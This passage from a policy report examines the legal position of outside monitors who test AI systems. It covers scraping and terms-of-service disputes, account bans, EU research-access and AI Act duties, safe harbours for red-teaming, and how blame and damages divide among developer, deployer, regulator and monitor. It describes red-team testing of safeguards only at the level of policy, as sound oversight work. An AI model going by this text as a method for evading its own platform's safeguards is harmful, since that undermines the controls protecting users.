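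Before Boasberg suspended it, the policy led some foreign researchers to stop or narrow their work and made others afraid to discuss theirs in public. The coalition has since asked him to clarify his order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page on the case, *CITR v. Rubio*.

Ahmed had brought a separate case in New York, which Judge Loretta Preska dismissed on 8 September 2026 because a recent appeal ruling meant she had no jurisdiction, not because she thought the government was right. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) quotes her remark that he "very well may have valid causes of action", and says that CCDH has asked her to extend the order protecting him from detention. The statement also mentions CCDH's estimate of Grok's sexualised images. That estimate can't have been the reason the government acted against Ahmed, because CCDH published it a month afterwards,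 in January 2026.

### Terms of service and hacking law

A monitor is safer from retaliation if its methods are clearly lawful, but it is often unclear whether they are. In the United States, breaking a website's terms is usually a breach of contract, not a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on recruitment websites to test the sites for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The same reasoning should protect a tester who opens a chatbot account as an imaginary 13-year-old, although judges elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

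Copying public pages is also unlikely to count as hacking. The Ninth Circuit said so in 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn users' public profiles. But hiQ lost later that year because a trial judge found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A monitor may therefore be safe from prosecution but still have to pay damages.

Breyer's ruling suggests that those damages will usually be small if the copying itself did no harm. X has since dealt with this problem by adding a clause to its terms, effective November 2024, under which anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes it $15,000 for each million. Someone who collected four million posts in a day would owe $60,000. X would not have to prove that it had lost advertisers, though a court could still refuse to enforce the clause.

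Terms of service can also limit where people may sue. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her that Grok had made. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to sue there. Law360's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* reports that a Texas judge let the company's case continue in October 2026. A monitor that opens an account to run tests may be agreeing to a similar clause.

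A company can stop a monitor without going to court by closing the monitor's account. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen, who was working with the scientist Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him. A ban takes little effort, works immediately, and often doesn't have to be explained. It can also end a study halfway through, since a tester who opens another account may be breaking the terms again.

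### A legal right to public data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act limits what the largest platforms can prohibit. Article 40(12) requires them to give qualifying researchers access, without undue delay, to publicly accessible data on their services, including real-time data where technically possible. Researchers at charities can qualify, as well as those at universities.

In return, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must be able to keep the data secure and protect people's privacy. They may request only the data their research needs, and may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Meta's secret testing of its rivals would fail the independence requirement. The law therefore makes monitors answer some of the questions that X raised about CCDH, but also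 gives them access to evidence.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping. The Commission also found that X's procedure for granting researchers access created unnecessary barriers. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court (case T-120/26). A ruling for the Commission will make it much harder for a large platform to use a ban on scraping against European researchers, but if X wins on this point, charities may have to ask for permission again.

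Article 40(12) has a serious gap for anyone who monitors AI. It covers only public data, and only from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can help a researcher count the images Grok posts on X, but not find out what a companion chatbot tells a teenager in private. A separate procedure under Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to internal data, but only from the designated services.

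### When the test would be a crime

Some tests are illegal however carefully the monitor runs them. In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978, even if software generates the image and no real child appears in it. A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture to see whether it will refuse may commit the offence if it produces one. The developer's own staff face the same risk, so a company may release a model without knowing whether its safeguards work.

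In November 2025 the British government proposed a way round this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material under strict conditions. This is a sensible exception to a law that should otherwise have very few. Letting anyone who claimed to be a researcher generate such images would be dangerous, because an offender could make the same claim.

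An authorisation scheme also means the state chooses the monitors. A charity without permission must not run the test and should only ask authorised bodies what they found. Those bodies need to be free to publish a failure and name the company. Otherwise the public would have to trust a small group of testers whose results nobody else may legally check by repeating the work.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who meet stated conditions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Some AI companies had already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws in good faith. But those promises often didn't cover someone who tested a chatbot for racism or dangerous medical advice, and they didn't necessarily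 prevent the company from closing that person's account.

Under the proposal, a company therefore promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws (the legal part) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work (the technical part). To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let an independent body, such as a university or non-profit, decide who counts as a researcher. Alternatively, it could offer an appeal, with reasons and a deadline, to anyone whose account it closes.

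The conditions require researchers to stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, protect any private data they come across, and report serious flaws before publishing them. Most of these are duties that any careful monitor should accept, but a company may use them to control publication. If it can extend the waiting period whenever it likes, or decide on its own that a critical report was not in "good faith", the researcher gains very little.

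Changing the law alone would not solve the problem either. A copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI would not have reopened Southen's account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend such an exemption. It thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the copyright rule in question.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A business that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would prohibit it. The business also promises to support a researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments go well beyond older promises about security flaws, and a common text saves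 researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company.

Adopting HackerOne's text is voluntary, and a business that adopts it can protect testers only on systems it controls. A bank could adopt the text for its help chatbot, but the developer that supplies the underlying model could still close the tester's account. Monitors should therefore check both companies' policies before they start and keep copies, because either company may change its terms later.

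A safe harbour also wouldn't have prevented most of the disputes described here. It might have covered CCDH's scraping, though probably not its use of another organisation's login. It wouldn't have stopped X from suing Media Matters over what it published, because safe harbours cover how researchers test a system, not whether their reports are true. OpenAI's subpoenas came from a lawsuit with someone else, and no company can promise researchers a visa. Monitors facing those threats depend on insurance, lawyers who will work for free, and laws like California's that let a court end a weak case early. Ending a case early matters because most of the cost in the CCDH case would have come much later, from exchanging documents and preparing for trial.

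## How responsibility is divided among developer, deployer, regulator and monitor

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to a pharmacy chain, which uses it to answer customers' questions about medicines. An update makes the chatbot recommend too high a dose of a blood thinner, and several patients suffer serious bleeding. The developer argues that pharmacists should have checked the answers. The pharmacy chain replies that it trusted the developer's tests. Both point out that a charity that tests the chatbot every month had just reported no failures. The regulator, which had not opened a customer's complaint, says it can't check every product.

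When many officials contribute to a government policy, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought individuals were responsible if their acts or omissions helped to cause the harm, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the alternatives of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

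In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, its manufacturer had removed safety locks that protected patients on earlier models, and its error messages were so frequent and obscure that operators learned to ignore them. The programmers, managers and operators could each point to somebody else's mistake.

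Shares of moral responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If two engineers must both approve an update, and each signs without reading it because they assume the other will read it, neither is only half to blame. Damages must have a fixed total so that the patients don't collect twice for the same injury. The developer in the pharmacy case is treating blame like damages, as if any fault it finds in the charity would reduce its own.

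### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

People usually assign responsibility by asking who caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who could have prevented it, and who benefited from the activity.

| Ground | Developer | Pharmacy chain | Regulator | Unpaid charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Released the faulty update | Gave patients the answers | Left a complaint unopened | Little, unless someone relied on its report |
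| Assigned role | Build a safe product | Advise customers safely | Enforce the law | Only what it said it would do |
| Ability to prevent | Could reverse the update | Could switch the chatbot off | Could order a withdrawal | Could warn people, if it knew |
| Benefit received | Sales | Sales and lower staff costs | None | Perhaps some donations |

The charity's causal contribution is hard to judge because its failure was an omission. If it had caught the wrong dose, the patients might not have been harmed, but the same is true of every other charity that could have tested the chatbot and didn't. Its clean report helped cause the harm only if it changed what somebody did, for example by leading the pharmacy chain to stop its own checks.

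Assigned roles quickly show who is responsible in many cases, but companies write some of those roles themselves. A developer's terms of service can require users to check every answer, but a patient who asks about a dose usually cannot check the answer. The charity chose its own role, which covers only the tests it announced.

Ability to prevent harm depends on knowledge as well as power. The developer could have reversed the update, and the pharmacy chain could have switched off the chatbot. The charity could do neither, but it would still be seriously responsible if it had found the wrong dose and kept quiet, even though nobody was paying it. Assigning responsibility on this ground alone would put the heaviest burden on the most competent monitors and excuse a developer too incompetent to find its own faults.

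Who benefits from an AI system is a better guide to who should pay for the harm it causes than to who is to blame. It is fair for a developer that earns money from a chatbot to cover the injuries that come with that business. But a programmer who gives away a dangerous model may be badly at fault despite earning nothing from it.

The philosopher David Miller argued in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) that no single principle works in every case, and that we should ask how strongly each one connects a party to the people who need help. In the pharmacy case, all four principles connect the developer and the pharmacy chain to the patients, but none strongly connects a charity that tested honestly, described its tests accurately and knew of no danger.

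### Whether a company can leave the watching to others

A company still has a duty to monitor its product when someone else is also monitoring it. It can't transfer that duty to anyone who hasn't agreed to take it, and most outside monitors haven't. Sidhu and colleagues found that major regulations and international standards typically give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems.

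Some duties stay with the person who holds them even when someone else agrees to do the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's car hit another vehicle when its brakes failed, about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them badly. The California Supreme Court still held the driver liable, because a driver can hire someone to maintain the brakes but can't transfer the responsibility for them. Courts apply this rule only to certain duties and may not extend it to monitoring an AI system. But if paying a professional doesn't always discharge a duty, free tests by an unrelated third party seem unlikely to do so.

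The claim is harder to defend when the developer knew about the monitor and openly relied on it. Suppose the developer emails the charity to say that the charity's dose tests are excellent, so it has stopped running its own. If the charity replies that it is happy to cover them, it may acquire a duty to the patients. But the developer keeps its own duty, and its email makes its position worse because it proves that the developer knew the tests were necessary and chose not to run them.

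A developer is often right to rely on an expert. A company with no pharmacists on its staff would be foolish to trust its own dose tests over a specialist's. But the company still has to make sure that the testing happens, find out what the tests cover, arrange to hear before they stop, and act on the results. A charity on a one-year grant can rarely promise everything this requires. If it did so under an agreement with the developer, it would become a contracted auditor, and the developer would still have to check that the arrangement was working.

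### When a monitor warns and nobody acts

Suppose instead that the charity did find the wrong dose and told the developer, which did nothing for a month. On Thompson's account, ignorance can excuse a person who contributed to a harm, but the warning removes that excuse for the developer.

A warning also changes what counts as reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

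Suppose a full check of the chatbot's dose advice costs $40,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss. Before the charity's warning, the developer reasonably puts the chance of that loss at one in 1,000. The expected loss is $10,000, so skipping the check isn't careless. After the warning, the developer should put the chance at perhaps one in 50, which raises the expected loss to $200,000, five times the cost of the check.

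A good report also makes the danger cheaper to check. If the charity supplies the exact prompts, an engineer can try them that afternoon for a few hundred dollars, so the developer has almost no excuse for not doing so. A vague post calling the chatbot "dangerous" only slightly raises the probability that the danger is real, and it gives the engineer nothing to try. Companies receive many such posts and can't investigate them all equally.

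The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had an early chance to investigate. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, a physicist at the Georgia hospital where the first overdose occurred asked whether the machine could have malfunctioned in a particular way. The manufacturer said it could not, and five more patients then received overdoses. The physicist had no proof, but the question was specific enough to deserve a proper test.

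A warning increases a regulator's moral responsibility in the same way, though it often creates no legal liability. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began sending evidence of Bernard Madoff's fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, more than eight years before the scheme collapsed. The agency's inspector general later criticised its failure to investigate such complaints properly, and the agency had to explain itself to Congress. When some of Madoff's victims sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the government was immune and didn't have to compensate them, because the law protects agencies' discretionary decisions about whom to investigate.

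Companies might also avoid reading warnings so that they can claim not to have known about a problem. Courts deal with this by asking what a company ought to have known as well as what it did know. A developer that deletes all the charity's messages unopened should therefore be in no better position than one that reads them and does nothing.

### The duty to monitor in European law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider, roughly what this report calls the developer, to monitor high-risk systems. Under the current text of *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the product's life. The data may come from deployers or other sources, so a provider can use a charity's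 findings, but it can't wait for the charity to send them. Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor high-risk systems according to the instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider.

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had just postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

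The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. That follows the wording, but the duty has little practical effect yet because Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The duty will probably begin to matter on the two postponed dates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

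A general chatbot like ChatGPT isn't automatically a high-risk system. The most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models come under separate rules, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply with them. The code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed its safety chapter.

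Signatories promise to monitor their models after release for "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. To help with this, they must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where that exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access isn't required for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

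The code also prohibits legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators if they meet conditions such as not disrupting the service and not misusing private data. A signatory can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These protections are strong, but the company still decides who qualifies, and a charity that studies eating disorders may not qualify because its subject isn't considered a systemic risk.

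Under the code, a published finding can trigger a legal deadline for reporting an incident. Signatories must look for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so they can't easily claim that they missed a widely reported one. Once a company becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

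The code also addresses the problem of many hands inside a company. Signatories must decide which board committee oversees systemic risk, which executives manage it, and who checks their work. A company can meet this requirement by following a model arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, has no responsibility for research or product development. A regulator can then ask a named person why the company did not respond to an outside warning.

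The Omnibus also gives legal weight to warnings about AI-generated sexual material. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The safeguards must include a way "to correct observed or reported misuse", so a company that ignores a charity's detailed report will find it harder to show that its safeguards were adequate. But the ban on intimate images covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so it would exclude many of the bikini images that researchers counted on X in January.

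The same law leaves fewer regulators able to shift responsibility to each other. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms. It can act on a complaint from the public. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it must say within four months whether it will act, or explain why not. A charity's own complaint triggers no such deadline, so the charity may do better to persuade a national authority to send the request.

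### Who pays under the EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out who compensates people harmed by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original date, 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026. Member states still have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

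An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover the loss of a job offer because of a biased screening tool.

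Under Article 13, a company's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the pharmacy chatbot was defective, its developer must pay the patients in full, even if it proves that the charity's tests were careless. A court may reduce the payment only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. The 1985 directive had nearly the same rule about third parties but left unclear whether software was a product.

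The charity isn't liable under the directive, which applies only to "economic operators" such as manufacturers, importers and distributors. A monitor could count as a manufacturer if it put its name on a product as if it had made it, but an ordinary safety badge wouldn't have that effect. The directive doesn't change national rules on contribution, so a developer that has paid the patients might still try to recover some of the money from the charity, but only if national law gave it a claim.

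An outside finding can also weaken a company's defence. Developers can normally escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This is almost impossible to argue if a charity had already found the defect using an ordinary account. The injured person can use the charity's report to show that a claim is plausible, and the court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

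A developer that still controls its product also can't avoid liability by blaming an old version. European Union law makes the developer liable for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Leaving a warning unanswered for a month is good evidence of such a failure.

### Dividing damages in the United States

American law on shared fault varies by state, but most states let a jury assign a percentage of fault to each party, including the injured person. Courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

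Suppose the pharmacy patients suffer $10 million of damage, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer ($7 million), 25% to the pharmacy chain as deployer ($2.5 million) and 5% to the monitor ($500,000). This assumes that the monitor owed the patients a duty and broke it, which would be unusual for a charity that only publishes its results. The monitor has only $200,000 to pay its share.

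Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The monitor pays all it has, which is $300,000 less than its share, and the patients bear that loss. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full $10 million from any party that can pay, and that party can then claim contributions from the others. The table assumes that the developer and deployer divide the shortfall in proportion to their fault, 70 to 25.

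| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $7,000,000 | $7,221,053 |
| Deployer pays | $2,500,000 | $2,578,947 |
| Monitor pays | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Patients receive | $9,700,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Patients lose | $300,000 | Nothing |

Joint and several liability is better for the patients, and the companies can easily afford the difference. But it can be terrible for a wealthy monitor. Suppose the developer and the pharmacy chain are bankrupt and have nothing left, and the monitor is a wealthy university. The university would have to pay all $10 million for a badly run test, which is 20 times its share. Several liability would limit its payment to $500,000 and leave the patients $9.5 million short.

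Many states have compromises. In Texas, joint and several liability generally applies only to a defendant with more than 50% of the fault. In this case the developer would have to cover what the monitor couldn't pay, but the monitor would never have to cover the developer. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. The Texas approach seems better for outside monitors, because it protects them from other people's debts without excusing their own mistakes. But when no defendant has more than 50% of the fault, the patients bear any shortfall.

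Several liability also gives companies a reason to blame people who aren't in court. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), a woman injured in a car her husband was driving sued another motorist. The jury found the husband and the other motorist equally at fault. Florida law at the time prevented her from suing her husband, but the state's Supreme Court still assigned him half the fault, so she lost half of her compensation for pain and suffering. Under this rule, the developer in the pharmacy case could save money by proving that the charity was careless, even if nobody had sued the charity and it wasn't in court to defend its tests.

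### Whether auditors need protection from lawsuits

Auditing AI companies could be financially risky, because one missed fault might cause damage far greater than the auditor's fee. Lord Steyn's fear in *The Nicholas H*, that lawsuits would make inspectors defensive, applies to AI auditors too. But an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, and it already has a reason to please the company that pays it.

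In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to satisfy both concerns. They propose that private auditors examine the leading developers using confidential information, and they recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would depend on following established best practices. It would also have to avoid a "liability gap", in which an injured person would have nobody to sue because the developer could escape liability by pointing to a clean audit and the auditor by pointing to its safe harbour.

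An early version of SB 813, a 2025 Californian bill on independent AI assessment, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. If the law had also protected the certifier, patients harmed by a certified chatbot could have been unable to get compensation from either the developer or the certifier.

Protecting only the monitor can also leave victims without full compensation. Suppose that in the pharmacy case the state makes the monitor immune but, as in *Fabre*, still lets the jury assign it 5% of the fault. Under several liability the patients would lose $500,000, more than they lost when the monitor could pay only part of its share. The remedy is to divide the full damages between the parties that can be liable. The developer would then pay about $7.37 million and the pharmacy chain about $2.63 million, and the patients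 would receive the full amount.

The EU's product liability rules avoid most of this problem because the manufacturer of a defective product owes full compensation even if others contributed to the harm. European countries could therefore protect monitors from lawsuits with little effect on the compensation people receive for physical injuries.

A cap on damages is another compromise. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company is liable for at most €16 million per audit for ordinary carelessness, but there is no limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. An auditor can insure against a known maximum and still has a good reason to do the work properly.

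The case for protecting monitors from liability is in some ways stronger when they are unpaid. They receive no fee that could pay for insurance, have no contract in which to limit their liability, and lack the internal records that would help them avoid mistakes. But they seldom owe anyone a duty of care, so immunity would mainly save them the expense of proving this in court.

Unpaid monitors should still be accountable for some kinds of mistakes, because a parent who trusts test results invented by a charity suffers as much as one who trusts results invented by a paid auditor. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects volunteers at non-profits from liability for careless mistakes but, sensibly, not for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate harm. It doesn't protect the non-profit itself or its salaried staff, so it would do little for most professional monitors.

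A similar law for AI could cover the organisation as well, if it had described its tests accurately and corrected known errors. The law should exclude a monitor that reported tests it never ran or kept quiet about a danger it had found. It should also state that a company can't use an outside monitor's clean result to reduce what it owes an injured person, so that protection meant for charities doesn't also limit developers' liability.

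### Verification organisations paid from a fund

A newer proposal would create examiners that belong to neither group. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. In its November 2026 design, an independent fund would pay these bodies, so a company could no longer reward a lenient examiner with more work. The fund's money would not come mainly from taxpayers.

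This would remove one of the main weaknesses of contracted audits. Kalkar and colleagues note that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and that disputes soon arose over publishing the findings.

Several American states have begun to build such a system, but few yet require anyone to use it. In September 2026, California enacted a later version of SB 813, which lets organisations apply for official designation but doesn't require developers or deployers to obtain an evaluation. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but the audit will cover only catastrophic risks, which probably exclude the pharmacy chatbot's wrong doses.

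Verification organisations should carry more responsibility than unpaid monitors. They would have an official role, confidential information and a reliable income, so they could prevent more harm and buy insurance. Payment from a neutral fund would make them more independent, but they would still be paid for their work. A cap on damages therefore suits them better than immunity, and the fund could include the cost of insurance in their fees.

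Under this design, a finding would apply only to a particular version, use, group of users and setting, and would list what the examiner left out. If an organisation approved the pharmacy chatbot in March and the developer updated it in April, someone would have to review the approval.

But each new institution is another party that could shift the blame after an accident. The verification organisation could blame the requirements it had to apply, the licensing body could blame the verification organisation, and the fund could say that it only supplied the money. Kalkar and colleagues reduce this risk by assigning separate tasks. Lawmakers would decide which systems need independent verification, an oversight body would decide who is qualified to do it, and the verification organisation would answer for its own tests and findings. The developer would still have to fix the chatbot, and the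 pharmacy chain would still have to decide whether to let patients use it.
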